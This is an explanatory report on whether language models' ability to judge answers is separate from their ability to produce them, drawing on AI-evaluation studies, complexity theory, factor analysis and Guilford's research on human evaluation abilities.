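# Whether Evaluation Is a Separate Ability from Generation in Language Models

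## What it would mean for evaluation to be a separate ability

People use language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, to do tasks such as answering questions, writing computer programs and proving theorems. They also use them to assess work that a person or another model has already done. For example, models grade answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and supply feedback for training other models. A model that is good at doing tasks may not be about equally good at assessing them. Assessment could be a separate ability, or it could reflect the same general capability that every other test measures. Which of these is true depends largely on what "separate" means.

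### Solving and judging

Generation, or solving, means producing an answer in response to a task. Evaluation, or judging, means assessing an answer that already exists, by a verdict, a score or a choice between answers. Verification is judging against an objective standard of correctness, as opposed to a preference. A critique is a statement of what is wrong with an answer. One sum can serve for all of these:

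| Role | What the model receives | What it should return |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 505579 + 900050 | 1405629 |
| Verification | The sum and the proposed answer 1505629 | "Wrong" |
| Critique | The sum and the proposed answer 1505629 | "The sixth digit from the right should be 4" |
| Choice between answers | The sum and two answers, 1505629 and 1405629 | "The second" |

The sum comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), for which OpenAI researchers trained models to write answers, judge them and critique them.

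When a question has a single right answer, a model that can solve it can also judge a proposed answer by comparing it with its own. It can check the sum of 505579 and 900050, for example, by doing the addition itself. But it can also check the sum without adding the two numbers. Dividing them by 9 leaves remainders of 4 and 5, so the correct total must be divisible by 9. The proposed total, 1505629, leaves a remainder of 1, so it is wrong. A judge that relies on this method will catch some errors and miss others, since it would accept 1045629, which is also wrong.

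Practical interest in this question comes from AI safety. Developers train models partly on human judgments of their output, and this stops working where people can no longer tell good output from bad. Supervising models on such tasks is the problem of scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the research as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Saunders and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a model points out possible flaws and a person decides. People found a deliberately planted flaw in a summary 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques, compared with 27 percent without them. These protocols are still mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production. They all need a supervisor who can judge work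 that it could not have produced, a requirement that would be hard to meet if evaluation and generation were the same ability.

### Level, structure and intervention

Three different claims go by the name of separateness.

A claim about level is that a model judges answers better or worse than it solves problems. The difference between its two scores is the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates this gap with a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?"

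A claim about structure would be that models that rank high at solving need not rank high at judging. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, measure this by ranking models in each role and correlating the two rankings. For 15 models, the rank correlation was 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on another. These results cover preferences, not correctness, and a single model, GPT-4o, set the standard in both roles. They also point out that the correlation can be high even if each model is often inconsistent. For example, a model may reject its own answer to a maths problem and still hold the same place in both rankings.

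An invented example with four models shows that level and structure are independent. The scores are percentages of problems, and the correlation is with the solving scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
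| Solves | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Judges correctly, case 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 1 |
| Judges correctly, case 2 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 0 |

In both cases the average model judges 25 points better than it solves, so the average gap doesn't distinguish them. In case 1 each model's judging score is half its solving score plus 50, so the judging scores add no information. In case 2 the solving scores don't help predict which models judge well. This difference matters for oversight. If model D needed a supervisor, every other model in case 1 would be a worse judge than D itself, but in case 2 model B judges better than D despite solving half as many problems. Subtracting 25 points from every judging score would eliminate the average gap in both cases and leave both correlations unchanged.

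*Variation in Verification* (2025) observes that verifying a solution is often easier than producing one, and concludes that verification deserves study as a distinct capability. The asymmetry is a fair reason for doing so, but it would be poor evidence that verification is structurally distinct, because case 1 has the same asymmetry without a distinct capability.

As a claim about intervention, separateness means that training can improve one skill and leave the other roughly unchanged. Correlations among existing models cannot settle this, because developers train most models on similar material by similar methods. The two skills might rise together only because developers improve both.

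*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can, at least in principle, learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. The theorem concerns implicit reward models, which are language models that score an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Such a model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that probability began at one in a billion, a tenfold increase would still leave a model that almost never solves the problem. Whether ordinary training keeps the two abilities apart is an empirical question.

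### The argument that checking is easier than finding

The best-known reason to expect a gap in level comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check.

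*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a given list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that some problems are far harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

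In July 2026, the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three variables to the Jacobian conjecture, which held, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) describes how to check it in minutes, by computing one determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and observing that three different points map to the same point. Finding the map was harder, because 1,329 coefficients have to cancel and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

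Several papers apply the argument to language models. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a solver has to discover a whole consistent chain of deductions, while a checker only has to see whether a proposed chain holds. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that verification is easier, on the ground that most people agree that P ≠ NP and language models are aligned with most people. This is weak support, because people's beliefs about P and NP are little evidence of how well a given model checks an answer.

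The argument depends on two things that a language model acting as a judge may lack. The first is a known checking procedure, which exists for the Facebook problem but not for a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that verifying such proofs can be daunting for experienced mathematicians, and cites the long controversy over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

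A more recent case shows that the same proof can be easy to verify with a mechanical procedure and hard to verify without one. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, at least on the first evening. Yet verification was routine with Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs in a formal language, and the proof came with a Lean certificate. Using Lean still requires judgment because, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, someone who translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly may end up with a valid proof of a different theorem.

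The other requirement is a checker that runs the procedure without error. A conventional program will look up 44,850 pairs correctly. If a language model did the same job in its written reasoning, with 99.99 percent reliability on each pair and independent errors, it would check every pair correctly about one time in ninety.

P and NP also concern only how work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, and Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks could do fine on the problems people care about. Davidson and colleagues go too far when they cite this distinction to say that solving many problems is "provably harder" than checking, because P ≠ NP has not been proved. They distinguish computational gaps from factual ones (recalling a name as against recognizing it) and aesthetic ones (admiring prose that one could not write), and complexity theory bears only on the computational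 kind. A model cannot work out from first principles that Paris is the capital of France, for example. For factual gaps they suggest other causes, such as having fewer options when saying true or false than when composing an answer. Even where checking is easier, it could be easier to the same extent for every model, which is case 1.

### Putting the two scores on one scale

Measuring a gap in level means comparing a solving score with a judging score, but guessing produces different raw scores on the two tasks. A model that guesses will be right half the time on yes-or-no verdicts but almost never on a six-digit sum.

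This alone can produce case 1. Suppose half the proposed answers are correct, and each model judges perfectly on the problems it can solve and guesses at random on the rest. The model that solves 20 percent of the problems judges those correctly, plus half of the remaining 80 percent, for a judging accuracy of 60 percent. The other models score 70, 80 and 90 percent. Judging accuracy exceeds solving accuracy by 25 points on average, even though none of the models has any judging ability beyond its ability to solve.

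The coin-toss figure of 50 percent holds only when correct and wrong answers are equally common. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the obvious trap: if 90 percent of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 90 percent without reading a word. The usual remedy is to score the two kinds of answer separately. Taking "correct" as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Their average is the balanced accuracy:

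balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 percent and a TNR of 0, and so scores 50, whatever the mix.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 violated a safety policy. One judge caught 76 percent of the violations and correctly cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses. The other caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90 percent to 85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81 percent to 75). A judge that never reported a violation would have higher plain accuracy than either, at 91.7 percent. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which an overseer worried mainly about missed violations may not want, so it seems best to report both rates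 alongside it.

Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 100 sets chance at zero. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking code that language models write, uses this scale, on which a constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the judging scores become 20, 40, 60 and 80 in case 1, the same as the solving scores, and 40, 80, 20 and 60 in case 2. The average gap disappears in both cases, but the correlations are still 1 and 0.

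Other corrections give different gaps. One formula in Davidson and colleagues subtracts the score that the best constant verdict would earn, but doesn't rescale the result so that a perfect score is 100. This would turn the 25-point lead into a 25-point deficit. Claims about level therefore depend much more on the scoring rule than claims about structure do.

Whatever formula is used, the measured gap between generation and evaluation depends on which wrong answers the judge sees. Davidson and colleagues observe that a judge will reject "Banana" as the French capital far more readily than "London", so an examiner can widen or narrow the gap by picking sillier or more plausible wrong answers. The choice of answers can also distort rankings of judges. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write answers whose flaws are harder to point out, so if each model judges its own answers,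 the strongest solvers have the hardest answers to judge. A fair comparison requires all the models to judge the same answers.

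## How factor analysis tests for a separate ability

A single correlation between solving scores and judging scores cannot show whether evaluation is structurally separate. Suppose that, across many language models, scores on one solving test and one judging test correlate at 0.70. Both tests may draw on the same ability, with luck and the quirks of each test keeping the correlation below 1, or they may draw on two distinct but correlated abilities. Telling these possibilities apart requires several tests of each kind and a method for analyzing all their correlations together. Psychologists developed such a method, factor analysis, to study human intelligence. It explains the correlations among many tests by a small number of unobserved variables, called factors or latent abilities.

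### Spearman's school marks

The method goes back to *General Intelligence* (1904), in which the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils at a preparatory school on six measures. These were four school subjects, musical talent, and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart ("pitch" below).

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
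| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it has held up well in later research on human abilities. Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink almost without exception from left to right and from top to bottom, so a measure that correlates strongly with one of the others tends to correlate strongly with all of them. He concluded that the measures all depend, to different degrees, on one common function, and otherwise on something specific to each.

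Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, notes that the samples were very small and that later researchers found narrower groups of related tests that Spearman's theory had left out. They kept the general factor to describe what those groups have in common.

The same reasoning applies to language models, with the models as test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that a benchmark, like a school examination, produces a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each question.

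### The common factor model

Spearman's idea becomes an equation for each score:

x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of language model i on test j, rescaled so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The factor f_i is the language model's level of the common ability, also scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading λ_j is how strongly test j is related to the factor. The remainder e_ij is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this test requires. The equation assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so two tests correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, λ_j λ_k.

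With many tests and several factors, matrix notation states the same thing more compactly:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this form in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* to look for stable habits in the behavior of 80 language models. R is the table of correlations among the tests. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Their product, ΛΛᵀ, gives the correlations that the factors produce. The diagonal entries of Ψ are the uniquenesses, the share of each test's variance that the factors leave unexplained, and its other entries are zero. With one factor, a test with a loading of 0.9 has a uniqueness of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

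This version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which is implausible for solving and judging. The more general form, R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, allows them to be correlated, where Φ is the table of correlations among the factors.

### Four tests, with one factor or two

In an invented example, two solving tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and two judging tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. If all four tests measure a single ability, the correlation between a solving test and a judging test is the product of their loadings. If the solving tests measure one ability and the judging tests another, and the two abilities correlate at 0.6, that product is multiplied by 0.6.

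| Pair of tests | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 1 and Solve 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Judge 1 and Judge 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Solve 1 and Judge 1 | 0.72 | 0.432 |
| Solve 1 and Judge 2 | 0.63 | 0.378 |
| Solve 2 and Judge 1 | 0.64 | 0.384 |
| Solve 2 and Judge 2 | 0.56 | 0.336 |

All six correlations are positive whether or not evaluation is a separate ability. This pattern, called a positive manifold, is therefore not evidence against a separate ability, although people sometimes read it that way. The evidence is in the relative sizes of the correlations.

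Four tests can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, one can multiply the two correlations together, which gives three numbers that psychologists call tetrad products:

| Pairing | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| (Solve 1, Solve 2) × (Judge 1, Judge 2) | 0.4032 | 0.4032 |
| (Solve 1, Judge 1) × (Solve 2, Judge 2) | 0.4032 | 0.145 |
| (Solve 1, Judge 2) × (Solve 2, Judge 1) | 0.4032 | 0.145 |

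With one factor, each product contains all four loadings exactly once (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), so the three products must be equal whatever the loadings are. With two factors, the products that pair solving with judging also contain the factor correlation twice, so they are multiplied by 0.6², or 0.36. Unequal products show that one factor is not enough, and the largest product shows which tests belong together. The size of the drop also gives the correlation between the two abilities. Dividing 0.145 by 0.4032 gives 0.36, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6.

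Spearman's table comes fairly close to the one-factor pattern. For classics, English, mathematics and music, the three products are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.40. Spearman also found a two-factor pattern, using a design much like the one needed here. He used two Latin tests (translation and grammar) and two French tests (prose and dictation). The Latin tests correlated with each other at 0.66, the French tests at 0.71, and the Latin tests with the French ones at 0.59 on average. Dividing 0.59 by the square root of 0.66 × 0.71 gives a correlation of 0.86 between what the Latin tests share and what the French tests share. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.60 between solving and judging in the two-factor world.

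Measured correlations have sampling error, so the products are never exactly equal. Liu and colleagues ranked 15 language models in both roles, and with a sample of that size, the standard error of a correlation near 0.6 is about 0.17. Even a gap as large as the one between 0.72 and 0.432 may well be hard to establish with so few models.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

Luck alone keeps a correlation below 1. A short benchmark ranks language models partly by which questions happened to be on it, and two such benchmarks will disagree even if they measure exactly the same ability. Psychologists express this as a test's reliability, the correlation that one would expect between its scores and those from an equally good second version of it. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

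corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a solving test and a judging test correlate at 0.80, and their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.80 / √0.72, or about 0.94. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the raw correlation leaves 36 percent of the variance unshared, while the corrected one leaves only 11 percent. Much less of the variance could therefore reflect a separate ability than the raw correlation suggests.

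Spearman checked the reasoning with a rifle-range experiment. A man and a woman each shot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers the man hit correlated with those the woman hit at only 0.52, because neither was a perfect shot. The man's own rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The correction raised the correlation between the two shooters to 1.00, which was the right result because both had aimed at the same numbers.

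Researchers seldom have a second version of a benchmark, so they usually estimate its reliability by splitting it in half. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, randomly divide each model's runs on each task into two halves and correlate the two sets of averages. They then convert this correlation, r, to 2r / (1 + r), because each half contains only half the data. They repeat this ten times and take the mean. A judging test whose halves correlate at 0.67 would have a reliability of about 0.80.

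The corrected correlation is quite sensitive to these reliability estimates. If the judging test's reliability were 0.90 instead of 0.80, the corrected correlation would fall to 0.89, and if it were 0.70, it would rise to 1.01. A correlation above 1 is impossible. Spearman attributed such values to chance or to repeated measurements that actually tap different abilities, which makes a test look less reliable than it is. The correction also assumes that the errors on the two tests are independent. If both tests use the same questions, a language model that happens to know the relevant facts scores higher on both. The correction would then inflate a correlation that was already too high.

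### Finding the number of factors

Factor analysis comes in two forms. In exploratory analysis, the researcher doesn't specify in advance how many factors there are or which tests belong to which factor. After the researcher chooses the number of factors, the computer finds the loadings that reproduce the correlations as closely as possible.

That choice depends on the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Once the uniquenesses are subtracted, each eigenvalue measures how much of the tests' variance one factor explains. In the one-factor case above, one eigenvalue is 2.58 and the rest are zero. In the two-factor case, two are nonzero, 2.07 and 0.51. The larger accounts for 80 percent of their total, even though judging is a separate ability by construction. If solving and judging correlated at 0.9, it would account for 95 percent. We should therefore expect a dominant first factor whether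 or not evaluation is separate, and the question is whether the small second eigenvalue is real.

Purely random scores also produce eigenvalues above zero, because some tests will correlate by accident. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, measures how large these accidental eigenvalues tend to be. Zhao and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. They compute the eigenvalues of the real data and sort them from largest to smallest.
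2. They generate 500 sets of random numbers with the same number of language models and measures as the real data, and compute the eigenvalues of each set.
3. They compare the largest real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the largest random ones, then the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
4. They keep factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart.

An older rule calculates the eigenvalues without first subtracting the uniquenesses and keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. Zhao and colleagues avoid it because it tends to keep too many factors. In the four-test example, though, it would keep too few. The second eigenvalue calculated this way is about 0.9, so the rule would discard a real judging factor.

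The last step, rotation, makes the factors easier to interpret. This is possible because many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Before rotation, the two-factor example would show a large factor on which all four tests load, and a small one on which the solving and judging tests load with opposite signs. Rotation turns these into a solving factor and a judging factor. Zhao and colleagues use a common type of rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated. It is a poor choice for solving and judging because it can't show how strongly the two abilities correlate.

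### Three rival structures

Confirmatory analysis starts from a hypothesis. The researcher specifies which tests load on which factors, fixes the other loadings at zero, and lets the computer find the values that bring the predicted correlations closest to the observed ones. Three structures matter most for evaluation:

| Structure | Where solving and judging scores come from | Values to estimate with four tests |
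|---|---|---|
| One factor | A single ability behind all the tests | 4 |
| Two correlated factors | A solving ability and a judging ability that may go together | 5 |
| Bifactor | A general ability behind all the tests, plus a solving factor and a judging factor independent of it and of each other | 8 |

A single factor does not fit the two-factor data. Loadings of 0.90 and 0.80 for the solving tests and 0.48 and 0.42 for the judging tests reproduce five of the six correlations exactly. But they predict a correlation of 0.20 between the two judging tests, and the actual correlation is 0.56. The judging tests correlate with each other far more than their relation to solving can explain, and a separate evaluation factor represents this extra correlation.

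Fit indices summarize how far a structure's predictions are from the observed correlations. The chi-square test checks whether the structure could be exactly right, and with thousands of test takers it rejects almost any structure. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) estimates the misfit per degree of freedom, and lower is better. The degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of values the structure estimates. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) measure how much better the structure fits than a baseline in which no tests correlate, with 1 as the ideal. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) compare rival structures and penalize each for the number of values it estimates.

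The usual cutoffs for good fit are rules of thumb that vary between papers. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) counts an RMSEA up to 0.05 and a CFI of at least 0.97 as good. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which fits six structures to more than 4,000 language models, cites an RMSEA of 0.06 and a CFI of 0.95. It also warns that statisticians calibrated the traditional cutoffs on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 variables, so they may be misleading at the scale of a public leaderboard.

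Factor analysis would support a separate evaluation factor if two correlated factors, judging and solving, fit the test scores clearly better than one, and if the estimated correlation between them were well below 1. In a bifactor analysis, the judging tests would need sizeable loadings on the judging factor after the analysis accounts for the general factor. A correlation close to 1, or judging loadings close to 0, would be evidence against a separate factor. The size of the difference matters as well as its statistical significance, because an analysis of 4,000 language models might well distinguish a correlation of 0.97 from 1. At that correlation, judging would share 94 percent of its variance with solving and would hardly be worth measuring separately.

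### Why bifactor models win too easily

The bifactor structure is the most attractive of the three for this question because it isolates what judging tests share beyond general ability. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, compared it with the higher-order structure, in which a general factor affects the tests only through the narrower factors. The higher-order structure resembles the correlated-factors structure, except that the general factor explains the correlations between the narrower factors. Across 166 comparisons using human ability tests and data from 1.7 million people, the bifactor structure fit better in more than 90 percent of cases.

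Part of the reason is that the higher-order structure is a special case of the bifactor one, with extra restrictions on the loadings, so the bifactor structure always reproduces the data at least as closely. The higher-order structure can score better only on indices that penalize extra parameters. Cucina and Byle cite a simulation by Morgan and colleagues in which the higher-order structure was true by design. Researchers going by indices such as RMSEA and CFI would still have chosen the bifactor structure 64 to 83 percent of the time.

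Kan and colleagues ran a similar simulation and came to a more favorable view of some of the indices. When the higher-order structure was true, it had the better BIC in every sample, and the bifactor structure had the better AIC in only 3.3 percent. They attribute the trouble to using RMSEA and CFI to rank rival structures, which is not the purpose of those indices. This seems a fair explanation of the difference between the two simulations. But switching to AIC and BIC helps only if the true structure is among the candidates. Kan and colleagues also generated data from a network, in which abilities influence each other directly and no general factor exists. The bifactor structure then beat the higher-order one every time, even on AIC and BIC, though both structures were wrong.

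Falk and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Parsimony in Model Selection*, call the underlying problem fit propensity, the tendency of a structure to fit any data well, including random data. AIC and BIC correct for it only roughly, because they account for the number of values a structure estimates but not how those values are arranged. Two structures with the same number of estimated values can therefore differ in how well they fit noise. Falk and Muthukrishna propose generating thousands of random correlation tables, fitting each structure to all of them, and seeing which one fits well even though the data are random.

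Their main example is a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire that 1,127 people answered. A single factor fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.15. Adding one factor for positively worded items and another for negatively worded ones lowers the RMSEA to 0.07. Another analysis they cite of the same questionnaire found that one factor was enough for most respondents and that the additional factors mainly accounted for inconsistent answers, even though the improved fit looks like strong support for three factors.

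Hardy and colleagues use a related check that would suit a study of judging. They shuffle the labels that assign questions to benchmarks and fit each structure again. If a structure fits nearly as well with shuffled labels, its good fit is weak evidence for the real ones. They found that flexible structures could keep a strong fit after shuffling. A real judging factor should lose most of its advantage when the "judging" and "solving" labels are shuffled across questions. They also caution that many entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so four thousand entries provide less evidence than four thousand independent test takers would.

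A bifactor analysis of solving and judging has a further difficulty. Cucina and Byle require at least three tests for every factor, which rules out the four-test example, where there are eight loadings to estimate from six correlations. The following two sets of loadings both reproduce the two-factor correlations, apart from rounding:

| Test | General, set A | Narrower, set A | General, set B | Narrower, set B |
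|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Solve 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Judge 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Judge 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

In set A, solving and judging each draw on a separate ability in addition to general ability. In set B, the general factor is solving ability, and only judging draws on an additional ability. Fit indices can't distinguish the two sets because both make the same predictions. Adding more solving and judging tests might not help. Tests of other capabilities, such as recalling facts or following instructions, would help more because they define general ability independently of solving and judging.

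### Ability or format

Even if a second factor is real, it may reflect test format rather than evaluation ability. Judging tests usually require a verdict or a choice between answers, while solving tests often require written work, so a factor that the judging tests share could be skill at choosing between options.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design for this problem, the multitrait-multimethod study, in which the researcher measures each ability (trait) by each of several methods. Tests of the same ability should correlate highly even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity).

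The four tests can illustrate this. Suppose that Solve 1 and Judge 1 are multiple-choice tests, while Solve 2 requires written answers and Judge 2 written critiques. The two factors, still correlated at 0.6, could follow either the ability or the format:

| Pair of tests | What they share | If factors follow ability | If factors follow format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 1 and Solve 2 | Ability | 0.72 | 0.432 |
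| Judge 1 and Judge 2 | Ability | 0.56 | 0.336 |
| Solve 1 and Judge 1 | Format | 0.432 | 0.72 |
| Solve 2 and Judge 2 | Format | 0.336 | 0.56 |
| Solve 1 and Judge 2 | Neither | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Solve 2 and Judge 1 | Neither | 0.384 | 0.384 |

Both columns contain the same six numbers, so parallel analysis would find the same number of factors in each. Only the position of the high correlations shows whether the second factor has anything to do with judging. If every solving test had required writing and every judging test had required choosing an answer, no statistical method could have separated ability from format. Similarly, a study that compares solving mathematics problems with judging essays may find a difference between mathematics and essays rather than between solving and judging.

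### A factor is a summary

Even if a judging factor passed all these tests, it would still be only a compact description of how scores vary across language models. Spearman acknowledged this limit in 1904, comparing his work to the study of electricity, which physicists could measure precisely without knowing its real nature. He left the nature of the common function as "a later and very different task".

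Network theories show why the caution is necessary. According to the mutualism theory of intelligence, human abilities correlate because they help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary improves reasoning, and better reasoning helps people learn words. Factor analysis of such data yields a general factor even though no general ability causes the correlations. Kan and colleagues compare the general factor to "general health", which usefully summarizes many symptoms but does not cause any of them.

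Truong and Koyejo use the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's stricter definition, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A factor model's good fit cannot establish this, because a network model, in which skills affect one another directly, can often predict the same correlations as a model with a latent ability.

A factor may also reflect known differences in how language models are designed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores can be largely a proxy for model size. A judging factor could similarly reflect which developers chose to train their models on grading tasks. That difference between models would be real and might be useful for picking a judge, but it would not show that judging works differently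 from solving within any one model.

The results also depend on which language models are tested. Suppose solving and judging correlate at 0.90 across models ranging from very small to very large. Among models with half that spread in solving ability, the correlation would drop to about 0.72, even if judging depended on solving in the same way. Judging would seem more separate only because these models were more alike in solving ability. Conversely, if every model had distinct internal machinery for judging and it worked equally well in all of them, factor analysis would find no judging factor, because there would be no differences for it to explain.

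## Evaluation as an ability in human intelligence research

Long before researchers asked whether language models have a separate ability to evaluate, psychologists asked the same about people. J. P. Guilford of the University of Southern California proposed that evaluation is one of five basic mental operations. He and his colleagues then wrote dozens of tests and used factor analysis to look for the abilities his theory predicted.

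### Guilford's five operations

Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, define the operations roughly as follows:

| Operation | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Cognition | Recognizes or understands information |
| Memory | Stores information and retains it |
| Divergent production | Generates many varied answers |
| Convergent production | Generates the one correct or conventionally best answer |
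| Evaluation | Decides whether information meets a criterion, such as correctness or suitability |

Solving a problem with one right answer is closest to convergent production. Each ability in the model combines one of the five operations with one of four kinds of content (such as symbols or the meanings of words) and one of six kinds of product (such as classes or relations). This gives 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 abilities, 24 of which are kinds of evaluation. By 1966, Guilford and Hoepfner had counted 13 of the 24 as demonstrated.

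Their evaluation tests vary a great deal in difficulty and subject:

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Symbol Identities | Judge whether two words or two numbers are the same |
| Best Number Class | Decide which class earns a number the most points, with 3 for a square and 4 for a prime |
| Logical Reasoning | Judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises |
| Unlikely Things | Pick the two most incongruous details in a sketch of an everyday scene |

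All the evaluation tests on their list require a verdict or a choice, while many of the production tests require a written answer. Any difference between the two groups of tests could therefore come from the answer format.

### A study of verbal judgment

Nihira's doctoral dissertation under Guilford, *A Factor Analysis Of The Semantic-Evaluation Abilities* (1965), tested the part of the theory that concerns judging verbal material. The participants were 474 eleventh-grade students from two high schools in Los Angeles County.

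The main difficulty was that nobody can judge a statement without understanding it. Nihira tried to write tests in which only the judging was hard, by using easy words, stating the criterion clearly and making the options about equally attractive. In Verbal Analogies III, for example, the relation between the first two words is obvious, but it is hard to choose the word that best completes a second pair with the same relation. In Double Descriptions, students choose the object that best fits two stated attributes, such as roundness and hardness.

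Nihira concluded that three of the six predicted evaluation factors had good support and two had weaker support. The sixth, which concerned judging new uses for familiar objects, did not appear. The following year, Guilford and Hoepfner nevertheless counted it as demonstrated.

The results for individual tests are less favorable than this summary. Among students who took all 25 tests meant to measure evaluation, only 11 of the tests had a loading of at least 0.30, Nihira's threshold, on the factor he had designed them to measure. At least eight loaded on comprehension factors instead. One of these was Synonyms, in which students choose between words that fit almost equally well. Nihira had expected the close options to make it a test of judgment, but they seem to have made it a harder vocabulary test, because telling similar words apart requires knowing precisely what they mean. A benchmark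 in which language models choose between two nearly equal answers could have the same problem.

Two other tests come close to measuring what this report calls critique. In Seeing Problems, test takers name problems that an object might cause, and in the Apparatus Test they suggest improvements to common appliances. Earlier studies had treated this sensitivity to problems as a kind of evaluation. In Nihira's data both tests loaded on a factor for anticipating consequences, which belongs to cognition in Guilford's scheme.

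The factors also depended heavily on which tests were included. Nihira ran two further analyses, with fewer tests, on groupings of the students, and the factor for judging implications disappeared from both. He thought this was probably because they lacked its leading test, Sentence Selection. Even parts of the same test could load on different factors. In the full battery, the first part of an ordinary analogies test loaded on an evaluation factor (0.33) and the rest on a comprehension factor (0.52).

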